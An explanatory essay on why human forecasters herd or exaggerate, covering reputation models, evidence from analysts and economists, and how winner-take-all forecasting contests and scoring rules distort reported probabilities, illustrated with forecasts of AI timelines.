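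She would look better if people thought her evidence had pointed to mid-2037. To give that impression, she has to announce spring 2041, halfway between mid-2037 and 2045. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the evidence she appears to have had and the actual date then falls from 10.3 years to 7.1. In general, if honesty requires her to give her signal a weight of w, she does best with a trusting audience by giving it a weight of w². The same applies to a forecaster who expects a later date than everyone else. If her evidence points to 2060, her honest forecast is mid-2052, but she would announce autumn 2048.

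How far she moves depends on how good her evidence is compared with the public's.

| Precision of her evidence relative to the consensus | Honest forecast | Forecast to a trusting audience | Shift towards 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2041.3 | 2044.1 | 2.8 years |
| Equal | 2037.5 | 2041.3 | 3.8 years |
| Three times | 2033.8 | 2036.6 | 2.8 years |

A forecaster has a reason to shift her forecast away from her honest estimate only when her own evidence is imperfect and there is also public information. The handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) explains that she wants to use the public information to get closer to the truth, while her audience wants to remove it to see what she contributed.

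### Why a suspicious audience gets vague forecasts

The audience might learn to expect this and correct for it. If it knew that she gave her evidence a weight of only a quarter, it could again work back to 2030, and she would then want to move still closer to 2045. The same problem affects any rule that assigns a different forecast to each signal, because the audience can always infer the signal and she will always want it to infer a different one. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that no such rule can last once the audience understands her motives.

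Forecasts can stay vague. In the simplest stable arrangement they describe, the forecaster says only whether her evidence points to a date before or after the consensus. With the numbers above, an audience told "earlier" should expect the capability around mid-2039, and one told "later" should expect it around mid-2050. A forecaster whose evidence points to 2044 and one whose evidence points to 2020 both say "earlier", and no one can tell them apart. If either tried to be more specific, the audience would have no reason to believe her. In another stable arrangement, the forecaster says the same thing whatever she knows, and everyone ignores her.

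The dates that the audience infers from these vague forecasts are correct on average, but the forecasts leave out some of the forecaster's information. In this example, an honest forecast would have halved the variance of the audience's estimate, and the two-word version achieves 2/π of that reduction, or about 64%. Statements such as "sooner than most people think" and "much further off than the hype suggests" are familiar in discussions of AI. The model gives one reason why a well-informed person might be no more specific than that, though caution or a lack of evidence could produce the same words.

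An audience can restore honest forecasting by promising in advance to judge a forecaster only by how close her forecast is to the outcome, without trying to work out what she really knew. Scoring rules are promises of this kind. Employers and newspaper readers don't usually make such promises, and would find it hard to keep them when a forecast was close but obviously copied.

### Sharing the blame and standing apart

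The forecaster in this model would behave the same way if there were no other forecasters. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) studied what happens when the audience can compare two people. They assumed that skilled people tend to see the same evidence, because there is only one truth, whereas unskilled people make unrelated mistakes. The audience therefore has more reason to think that someone who was wrong is skilled but unlucky if a colleague made the same mistake than if she was wrong alone.

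An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and half of all forecasters are skilled. Skilled forecasters all see the same clue, which is right 80% of the time, while each unskilled forecaster is effectively making her own random guess. Two forecasters speak in turn, and the audience, assuming both are honest, estimates how likely the second is to be skilled.

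| Second forecaster's result | Chance that she is skilled | Chance that she is the only skilled one |
|---|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 65% | 22% |
| Right, alone | 53% | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 46% | 15% |
| Wrong, alone | 13% | 13% |

In the middle column, her reputation is higher if she agrees with the first forecast, whether she turns out to be right or wrong. If her own clue contradicts that forecast, she can't tell which is right. Copying the forecast would give her an expected reputation of about 56%, compared with 33% for reporting her own clue. So she copies, and her forecast adds no information to the first.

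Matthias Effinger and Mattias Polborn (2001) changed one assumption, supposing that an expert is worth most when she is the only good one available, as when a client needs just one adviser. The relevant figures are then in the last column. If her clue contradicts the first forecast, she gets 33% by dissenting and 19% by copying. Even if her clue agrees with the first forecast, she does slightly better by contradicting it, with 24% against 20%. The audience again learns nothing from her forecast, because she contradicts the first one whatever her clue is.

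Forecasters who know how good they are also have a reason to depart from the consensus. A skilled forecaster gives her own evidence more weight, so her honest forecasts are further from the consensus on average. Boldness therefore looks like skill, and others may imitate it. Ottaviani and Sørensen accept that their result depends on forecasters knowing no more about their own ability than the audience does. Forecasters who know their ability well enough exaggerate their differences from the consensus instead of herding towards it.

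Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole (1996) isolated this effect in a model of a manager who makes a series of visible decisions about something the audience never observes. At first she overreacts to new information to look like a quick learner. Later she hardly reacts, because a large change of course would suggest she had been wrong.

Forecasters usually have several of these motives at once. In a model by Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters want both to look well informed and to win a contest, and the wish to win favours exaggeration. The stronger motive determines the direction of the bias, and forecasters are honest only if the two motives offset each other exactly.

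### What happens to stock analysts who dissent

The best evidence on these motives comes from brokerage analysts, who forecast companies' reported profits. Their forecasts are on record, anyone can calculate the consensus, and the companies usually release the actual figures within months. Researchers can also see which analysts keep their jobs.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared analysts' forecasts with their career outcomes. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, as one would expect if employers were still forming opinions of them. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts seem to have understood this, since they stayed closer to the consensus,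 issued forecasts later and revised them more often.

This finding is important because the study adjusted for accuracy. A newcomer who dissented ran an extra risk of dismissal even if she was no less accurate than her colleagues. But the study doesn't show that boldness itself caused the dismissals, because analysts who ignore the consensus may also differ from others in ways that employers can see but researchers can't.

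Employers may also prefer errors in one direction. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that relatively accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better. When analysts covered shares that their own firm was helping to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. This differs from herding because the analysts who did well were on the optimistic side of the consensus. It suggests that the reward for boldness depends on who benefits from the forecast.

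Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, called a revised forecast bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and called the others herding. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had been accurate before or worked for large brokerages, and less likely if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were more accurate, and the errors in herding forecasts suggested that those analysts had left out some of what they knew.

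In that study, "herding" describes how a forecast moved, whatever the reason. An analyst who moves towards the consensus may be learning from news she had missed. Still, if bold forecasts are more accurate and newcomers lose their jobs for making them, brokerages may be discouraging junior staff from sharing useful information.

### Older economists and more radical forecasts

In *Macroeconomic Forecasts And Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995, published in a journal in 2002), Lamont studied the forecasts of the next year's output, unemployment and consumer prices that the magazine Business Week collected at the end of each year. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the sample covered 1971 to 1992 and included 118 economists and 15 computer models. Lamont reasoned that if forecasters cared only about accuracy, their age would not affect how far their forecasts differed from those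 of others. He found that they made more radical forecasts as they grew older and more established. These forecasts were generally less accurate, so forecasters' accuracy declined as they became more established.

Two years later Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, ran the same test on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He attributed the conflict to the Philadelphia survey's anonymity, since Business Week's forecasters were named. Ottaviani and Sørensen, however, read Stark's analysis as a sign that anonymous forecasters face much the same incentives as named ones, perhaps because, as others have argued, they give the survey the same numbers they sell to clients.

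### Testing whether forecasts overshoot

Distance from the consensus is a poor measure of herding, because an honest forecaster with little evidence of her own will also stay close to it. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) instead tests for herding by comparing forecasts with outcomes. An honest forecast should be equally likely to be too high or too low, whether it is above or below the consensus, as Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann explain in applying the test to forecasts of American housebuilding.

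The forecaster whose evidence pointed to 2030 can illustrate the test. Her forecast overshoots if the capability arrives later than she predicted, because she has then moved too far from the consensus of 2045. Given what she knows, the chance of overshooting is 50% if she gives her honest forecast of mid-2037, 30% if she herds and says spring 2041, and 70% if she exaggerates and says late 2033. Nobody can tell from a single outcome which she did, but over thousands of forecasts, overshooting should happen less than half the time if forecasters herd and more than half the time if they exaggerate.

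Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts overshoot, which is the opposite of herding. Their forecasts were too far from the consensus, in the direction of their private information. The test allows for analysts sharing information and for shocks that surprise a whole industry. Many earlier studies treated each forecaster's error as a separate piece of evidence, although a single recession could account for all the errors. Pierdzioch and colleagues also found overshooting in the housing forecasts.

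*Do financial analysts herd?* applies a different method to the same database of earnings forecasts and gets a different answer, reporting strong evidence of an incentive to herd. It uses a natural experiment based on the idea that forecasters who want to resemble each other will bunch more tightly as their number grows, while those who want to differ will spread out.

Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market* applies several tests to one large dataset, which makes it easier to see how much the results depend on the method. The data are forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar between the mid-1990s and 2024, at horizons of one to twelve months, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. A test of whether forecasters revised towards the current consensus indicated herding in 86% of cases. When the test used the previous consensus instead, the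 figure fell to 44%. The second version is more convincing because forecasters can't copy a consensus that doesn't exist yet, and news that reaches everyone in the same month would move their forecasts together even without herding. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor its opposite in 51% of cases, and in most of the rest forecasters moved away from the consensus.

These forecasters also overreacted to news, and more so in longer-range forecasts. The overreaction was statistically significant for one of the nine currencies at one month, five at three months and all nine at six months. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the disagreement among forecasters to differing views and random error.

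Forecasters can overshoot out of sincere overconfidence as well as a wish to impress. Suppose a forecaster believes her evidence is three times as precise as the consensus, when it is only equally precise. She will honestly say late 2033, the same date an exaggerator might choose. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) found that individual economic forecasters typically overreact to news, and an earlier draft explains this with a psychological model of how people form beliefs. The overshooting test can't distinguish exaggeration from sincere overconfidence. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because changing the rewards will do little to correct someone who believes what she says.

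### Famous correct predictions

Audiences often judge forecasters by one memorable success. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They tested this in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, which asked about 50 people for forecasts every six months. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, they used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average. The economist with the most forecasts that were both extreme and accurate had by far the worst overall record. In a later interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) added that the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

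One example is Sung Won Sohn, a bank chief executive who raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 after visiting a company that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He came first in the survey that year, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous years.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 questions have an extreme outcome. A reckless forecaster who predicts extreme outcomes on 40 questions chosen at random can expect to get 2 right, with 38 false alarms and 3 misses. A careful forecaster predicts only 3 and gets 1 right, with 2 false alarms and 4 misses. The reckless forecaster makes 41 errors and the careful one makes 6, but people who see only the successes will pick the reckless forecaster as the better expert, because that forecaster has twice as many.

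Keohane applies this to Nouriel Roubini, the economist who warned in 2006 of a housing collapse and a severe recession. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009 and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600. Oil ended the year just under $80, and the index ended it above 1,115. One success and a few errors chosen by a journalist don't prove whether someone is a good forecaster. Denrell and Fang's finding is also about people who make many extreme forecasts, so it doesn't count against someone who rarely makes them and has good reasons when she does. For AI, the finding means that an early believer in rapid progress and an early sceptic about a product that later failed should both have to show the rest of their predictions.

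### How these findings fit together

Clement and Tse found bold forecasts more accurate, while Lamont found them less accurate, as did Denrell and Fang. The studies measured different things. A stock analyst who revises her forecast away from everyone else's has often just learned something about a company. Economists who forecast next year's inflation for a survey work from much the same published statistics, so an unusual forecast is more likely to reflect an unusual opinion or a wish for attention. Boldness seems to improve accuracy when forecasters have private information and reduce it otherwise. If so, people who forecast the arrival of powerful AI from public benchmarks resemble the economists, and someone who has seen an unreleased model may resemble the analyst.

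The differences between junior and senior forecasters fit the theory reasonably well. It predicts that young forecasters who don't yet know how good they are will be cautious, and that older ones who think they know will be bold. Hong and colleagues and Lamont both found that pattern. Prendergast and Stole predicted the reverse, but their model concerns decisions whose correctness the audience never sees, whereas earnings and inflation forecasts can be checked against figures published on schedule.

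The finding that junior analysts avoid dissent is compatible with the finding that analysts overshoot, because the first compares junior analysts with senior ones and the second describes the average across all analysts. Junior analysts could stay closer to the consensus than their seniors and still be further from it than their evidence justifies. They might exaggerate less than their seniors, or they might know less, in which case honest forecasts would stay near the consensus even without any fear of dismissal. Together, the studies give more support to the view that professional forecasts overshoot than to the view that they generally herd. The evidence that dissent damages careers is strongest for people who are just starting out.

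### Telling herding from learning

Agreement is weak evidence of herding. The forecaster who moves from 2030 to mid-2037, halfway to the consensus, is right to move that far, because the consensus contains information that she lacks. Only her further move to spring 2041 is herding. Readers see only her final date, so they can't tell how much of the change was herding.

Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that honest forecasts must vary less than outcomes, since outcomes also contain surprises that no one could foresee. With the numbers in the example, honest forecasts would have half the variance of the actual dates. Lower variance is therefore not proof that forecasters are timid, though the press often treats it as such. Forecasters who disagree for ordinary reasons can also look as though they herd. Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showed that many causes of disagreement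 produce false positives in the usual tests for herding.

A slow-moving consensus isn't proof of herding either. In the March 2018 draft of their study, Bordalo and colleagues report that individual forecasters overreact to news while the average of their forecasts underreacts. Both can happen because each forecaster reacts only to her own news. Suppose nine forecasters have independent evidence of equal quality, averaging 2030, while the old consensus says 2045. Each one honestly gives the old consensus half the weight, so their forecasts average mid-2037. Someone who could see all the evidence would give the old consensus only a tenth of the weight and say mid-2031. The average is six years too late because all nine forecasts include the same old information. If all nine forecasters also herd toward the old consensus, their average moves to spring 2041.

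### What herding costs the group

A group can herd while every member's record looks perfectly calibrated. Suppose nine people forecast a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening. For every event, each person has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, so she forecasts either 70% or 30%. Now suppose eight of them ignore their clues and copy the first person's forecasts.

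| | Everyone uses her own clue | Eight copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| How often the events given 70% happen | 70% | 70% |
| Each person's average quadratic loss | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| How often the majority is on the right side | 90% | 70% |
| Justified confidence when all nine agree | 99.95% | 70% |

The individual records in the first two rows are identical, so neither a calibration test nor a proper score would reveal the copying. But copying leaves the group with one clue instead of nine. A reader who sees nine people agree may assume that they reached their opinions separately, and so become almost certain of something that has a 30% chance of being wrong, even though none of the forecasters was overconfident.

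The group's average is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the nine are independent and split seven to two, their forecasts average 61%, but their combined evidence justifies a forecast of almost 99%. If eight of them have copied the first, the average is 70%, which is also what the evidence justifies. To turn an average into a good forecast, a reader needs to know how independent the forecasters were. Median forecasts of AI risk don't include that information, and people who attend the same conferences and read the same papers probably share many of their clues.

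Exaggeration does less harm to a group of this kind. If forecasters all overweight their evidence, or all shade their forecasts towards the consensus, by the same known amount, a reader can correct for it and recover the evidence. But she can't recover the evidence of a forecaster who copied someone else or said only "earlier". In practice, readers rarely know how much anyone exaggerates, and someone who relies on a single exaggerated forecast gets the full error.

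### From quarterly earnings to forecasts of decades

Stock analysts learn within months whether a forecast was right and then make another, so an employer can collect dozens of results before deciding whom to promote. A forecaster who says that powerful AI will arrive in 2037 gives her employer one result, which may come after she has retired. The longest forecasts in Allayioti and Garratt's data were for one year ahead. Disagreement and overreaction both grew as the forecast horizon lengthened within that year, but it isn't safe to assume that the trend continues to twenty years.

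The main models assume that the audience eventually learns the truth, and models without that assumption differ in their predictions. In Prendergast and Stole's model, where the truth stays hidden, people exaggerate at first and then refuse to change their minds. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast their work with a model by Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak (1996), in which the stock market judges managers' investments before the results are in, so managers choose what the market already believes is right. An AI forecaster whose reputation depends on this year's readers could follow either pattern, depending on whether those readers admire quick minds or agreement with their own views.

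Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that forecasters don't care what people do with the forecast, and their main model assumes that a forecast can't change the outcome. The first assumption doesn't always hold for stock analysts, as the preference for optimists shows. Both assumptions often fail for people who forecast AI catastrophe, since many of them hope their warnings will lead to precautions that prevent it.

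Finally, analysts who follow a company all see the same published consensus, but AI forecasters answer to several groups that disagree with each other. A test for herding could therefore give opposite results for the same forecast, depending on which group's consensus it used.

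## Prizes that go only to the best forecasters

The organiser of a forecasting competition announces in advance how she will judge forecasters, which employers and newspaper readers rarely do. Most competitions use a proper scoring rule, rank everyone by total score and reward only those at the top. A forecaster who wants the reward therefore cares about her chance of outscoring others, and the forecast that maximises that chance may be far from what she believes.

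Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that one large prize costs less to administer than many small payments and attracts more publicity, as when Netflix offered $1 million for the best predictions of its users' film ratings. Public attention also works like a prize. People remember who came first more easily than how accurate everyone was, and Marinovic and colleagues note that the most accurate forecaster gets far more attention than the runner-up.

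### Ten forecasters and one prize

Suppose ten forecasters all believe there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident this year. The one with the best quadratic score wins the prize, and a random draw settles ties. If everyone says 30%, each has a 10% chance of winning. One of them considers changing her forecast while the other nine stay at 30%.

| Her forecast | Wins if the incident happens | Wins if it doesn't | Overall chance |
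|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10 | 10% |
| 31% or more | Always | Never | 30% |
| 29% or less | Never | Always | 70% |

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that the chance of an AI disaster is 30%, and a single prize goes to the most accurate forecast, with ties settled by a draw. If they all say 30%, each has a 10% chance of winning. One who says 29% instead raises her chance to 70%, because she wins alone if there is no disaster. The others can do the same, so they undercut each other until they reach 0%. Once seven of them say 0%, the other three do better by saying 100%. Each of the seven then has a 70% chance of entering a seven-way draw, and each of the three has a 30% chance of entering a three-way draw. Everyone again has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can gain by switching. Anyone who honestly said 30% would have no chance. The ten forecasts still average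 30%, but readers see three people certain of disaster and seven certain of safety, when all ten believe the chance is 30%.

A prize for only the best forecaster can reward exaggeration even when the forecasters' beliefs differ. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival says 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she has a 20% chance of winning by her own estimate, because she wins only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting anything above 90% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

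Forecasters may also receive a payment for accuracy and something extra for beating a rival. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that someone with both motives should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose she receives $10 minus ten times her quadratic loss, plus a bonus of B dollars for outscoring a rival whose forecast could equally well be any number from 0% to 100%. If she says q, she beats him with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. The bonus therefore works like the penalty equal to the plain error, which favours saying 0% or 100%. If she believes p, her best forecast is

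q = p + B(2p − 1)/20,

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside it. A $5 bonus moves someone who believes 70% to 80%. A bonus of only $1 moves someone who believes 5% to 0.5%. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that such forecasters can look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated.

### Contests to predict a date

In a contest to predict a date, the closest forecast wins. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a contest with a very large number of entrants, each with some evidence of her own. Suppose one forecaster's evidence points to 2030, the consensus is 2045, and her honest forecast for the capability is mid-2037. If she gives a slightly earlier date, her chance of being right hardly changes, because that chance peaks at her honest forecast. But she would share the prize with fewer people if she won, since the other forecasts cluster around 2045. She therefore gains by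 moving away from the consensus.

Her rivals move too, which thins out the crowd near 2045 and reduces the gain from moving further. The process settles when everyone gives her own evidence a weight of

C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ]/(2ν),

where τ is the precision of each person's evidence and ν is that of the consensus. This is always more than the honest weight, τ/(τ + ν).

| Precision of the evidence relative to the consensus | Honest forecast | Contest forecast | Shift away from 2045 |
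|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2041.3 | 2038.5 | 2.8 years |
| Equal | 2037.5 | 2035.7 | 1.8 years |
| Three times | 2033.8 | 2033.1 | 0.6 years |

Poorly informed contestants exaggerate the most in proportion to what they know. Contestants in the top row give their evidence 43% of the weight instead of 25%, while those in the bottom row give it 79% instead of 75%. If the evidence were almost worthless, honest forecasters would all predict about 2045, but contestants' predictions would have a standard deviation of ten years, the same as the uncertainty about the date itself. A wide range of predicted dates in a contest may therefore contain very little information.

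With equally precise evidence, contest forecasts overshoot about 60% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest this may explain the overshooting that researchers found among stock analysts, whom several publications rank.

Exaggeration can even make a simple average of forecasts more accurate. The nine forecasters in the previous section had evidence that averaged 2030 and, when combined, justified a forecast of mid-2031. Their honest forecasts averaged mid-2037, but in a contest their forecasts would average late 2035, which is closer to mid-2031. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge a general result of this kind, which Lichtendahl and others published in 2013, but reply that better ways of combining forecasts outperform the simple average and can make use of honest reports.

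### Long contests, leaders and stragglers

Adding questions usually makes honesty more attractive. With one question, a slightly better score can turn a certain loss into a certain win. With 50 questions, the other 49 leave the result uncertain, so a slightly better score on one raises a forecaster's chance of winning only a little, and almost in proportion to the improvement. Each point then adds about the same amount to her chance of winning whether or not the event happens, which a proper scoring rule needs in order to reward honesty.

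*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for two forecasters who are close in skill and sufficiently unsure of each other's forecasts. Its upper limit on the distortion of any one forecast shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many questions.

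The argument fails for anyone who is far ahead or far behind. Suppose a forecaster trails the leader by 0.3 quadratic points before the last question, and both believe the event has a 70% chance. If both forecast 70%, they score the same on that question and she loses. If she forecasts 43% or less, she wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which gives her a 30% chance. The leader could guarantee a win by copying her forecast.

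Monroe and colleagues found a counterexample to the common belief that a long enough contest would make forecasters honest. In it, one forecaster knows the true probabilities, which are all 90% or 10%, and her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. She has a better chance of winning if she moves halfway towards them and says 70% or 30%. With 32 questions, she would lose about one contest in 1,200 if she forecast honestly and about one in 180,000 if she hedged. Hedging improves her chance of winning very little, but an organiser who wanted her probabilities would get numbers that are off by 20 percentage points.

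Monroe and colleagues conjecture that such runaway leaders are rare. They expect contests to have a group of good forecasters, each of whom has to beat the best of the others and so has a reason to exaggerate. This fits how at least one winner behaved. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then chose the forecasts most likely to put him in the top five. Monroe and colleagues also conjecture that the best forecaster usually wins a long contest, in which case the prize could go to the right person even if her stated probabilities were wrong.

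### What forecasting platforms reward

Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests to estimate the size of the problem. In one, a forecaster who knew the true odds competed against 30 others on five numerical questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast and 17.3% when she distorted two. With about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

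Longer contests still didn't reliably favour the best forecaster. In a simulation with 100 entrants and 30 questions, an entrant who knew the true odds reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some entrants who were slightly wrong in varying directions did so about 15% of the time. In a contest of ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful strategy was to pick the question closest to 50% and randomly declare it either certain or impossible. Honest forecasters of equal skill did worst, behind people whose errors were up to four times as large. These figures depend on the mix of entrants Sempere and Lawsen assumed, so they show that the distortion can be large but don't measure its size on any real site.

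The title of superforecaster is also awarded by rank. The Good Judgment Project, which ran the original tournament team, gave its top 2% the title and paid for them to travel to a conference. Good Judgment later recruited from its public site, where candidates needed the same rank and more than 100 predictions. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% begins about two standard deviations above the average. Someone who expects to score one standard deviation above average, with luck adding or subtracting about half of one, then has a 1.8% chance of the title. If exaggerating her forecasts lowers her expected score to 0.9 standard deviations above average but increases the effect of luck to 0.7 standard deviations, her chance rises to 5%. For someone who expects to score three standard deviations above average, the same changes would reduce the chance from 97% to 89%.

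Good Judgment's public site had a further problem that had nothing to do with rank. It averaged each forecaster's quadratic scores over the time that a question stayed open. If the event happened early, the question closed early, and the first few forecasts determined the whole score. If the event never happened, those forecasts counted for very little. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this rule is improper with a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster who says q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected loss of

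0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest when q is 74%. If an event had a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance after that, her best forecast for that day would be about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, but their formula doesn't give that figure.) Questions about whether a disaster will strike before a deadline often close early in the same way, so the rule would encourage forecasters to overstate the danger at the start. The remedy is to average over the time for which the question was due to stay open.

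Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw during the original tournament, but other participants voted to keep the rule. Its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. The flaw doesn't fully account for the superforecasters' record. Sempere and Lawsen think it might have given Good Judgment an unearned advantage of 10% to 20%, whereas the company claims that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team.

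Metaculus has since been moving to its Peer score, but even with a better score, forecasters still have an incentive to exaggerate when only the top places earn a reward.

Forecasters can also choose which results to publicise. Someone of average ability who enters a contest with 30 other people has about a 10% chance of finishing in the top three. If she enters ten such contests, she has a 64% chance of at least one top-three finish to advertise, and she need not mention the rest. This weakens the usual deterrent to exaggeration, since a bad result does her little harm if nobody hears about it. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, although organisers might then have to offer more money to attract entrants. Readers can protect themselves by asking for a list of every contest a forecaster entered.

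### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose any probability, so some changes to her forecast don't affect her chance of winning. They therefore use a lottery that gives more accurate forecasters a better chance of winning.

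On a single question with n forecasters, each person's score is one minus her squared error. Her chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

The comparison with the others' average comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments. The chances are never negative and always add up to 100%. For four forecasters, they might be as follows.

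| Forecast | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0% | 34.3% |
| 30% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 29.7% | 26.3% |
| 90% | 37.7% | 7.7% |

If the second forecaster believes the probability is 30% and reports it, her overall chance of winning is 28.7%. Reporting 0% instead would lower it to 26.4%. If the prize went to the best score, her honest forecast could never win, and reporting 0% would give her a 70% chance.

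Witkowski and colleagues offer two ways to extend the lottery to several questions. The first, ELF, averages each person's chances across all the questions and holds one draw. Honesty remains the best strategy even if the outcomes are correlated, and better forecasters always have a higher chance of winning. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. Under the second, I-ELF, the organiser holds a separate draw for each question and awards the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent, honesty is still the best strategy, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

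*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, with n forecasters, the lottery may need more than (n/4) log n questions to pick a near-best forecaster reliably. That is about 115 questions for 100 forecasters and 1,700 for 1,000. The paper proposes making each forecaster's chance of winning grow exponentially with her total score. This needs far fewer questions when there are many forecasters, but the forecasts are only approximately honest.

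The lottery also gives people little reason to work hard. Suppose a forecaster's research reduces her average quadratic loss from 0.21 to 0.16, a big improvement. In an ELF contest with 100 people, that improvement raises her chance of winning by only 0.05 percentage points. If the prize were $50,000, the amount Metaculus offered in a tournament on AI progress, her research would raise her expected winnings by $25. Sempere and Lawsen warn that an organiser who rewards effort by making the chance of winning depend more strongly on score will bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

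The lottery would improve forecasts of rare catastrophes least. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting can give forecasters with better logarithmic scores a better chance of winning, because those scores have no limit. With quadratic scores and ten forecasters, someone who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.01% lowers her chance of winning by only about 0.001 percentage points. The lottery may also fail to produce honest forecasts in practice. It rewards people with chances of winning a fixed prize, as did the experiment in which students often misreported probabilities they had just been told.

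### Why contests about AI get less relief

A long contest helps only if its questions are reasonably independent, and questions about AI often aren't, because so many depend on how fast the technology advances.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) includes an example, adapted here, of how such a prize can reward overconfidence. A contest has 20 questions about what AI will be able to do in five years. Each has a 75% chance of resolving "yes" if progress is fast and 25% if it is slow, and both speeds are equally likely. The best forecast anyone can make is 50% on every question, and one contestant gives it. A second says 75% on every question, as if sure that progress will be fast, and a third says 25%, as if sure that it will be slow. Whichever speed occurs, one of these two rivals will probably beat the first contestant, who wins only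 about 10% of the time. With 100 questions she wins about 0.3% of the time, because the extra questions make it clearer which rival guessed the right speed. Contestants therefore have a better chance of winning if they commit to fast or slow progress than if they admit that they don't know.

Frongillo and colleagues show that the exponential lottery still works if strong correlations are confined to small groups of questions. The number of questions needed to guarantee a good winner grows with the square of the group size, so groups of five require 25 times as many questions as independent ones. Even without strong correlations, the guarantee requires an impractical number of questions. With 100 forecasters, it takes about 390,000 to guarantee a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula has to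 cover the worst case. But the guarantee doesn't help if every question depends on the speed of AI progress, because all the questions then belong to one group.

ELF would still encourage honest forecasts in such a contest, but it would choose the winner almost at random. I-ELF loses its guarantee of honesty, and no method can reliably identify the best forecaster from what is close to a single outcome. An organiser could avoid the conflict by paying each forecaster according to their own score, but would then give up the single large prize that attracts entrants.

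## Whether audiences and accountability curb overconfidence

Public forecasters who don't enter contests are penalized for overconfidence only if readers, employers and officials stop believing them after a wrong forecast. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly by giving them advice from advisers who differ in confidence and accuracy. People think less of advisers who were confidently wrong, but only if they find out about the error, and many don't check.

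### Why confidence sells

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to judge two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and his confidence influenced how much they thought he knew.

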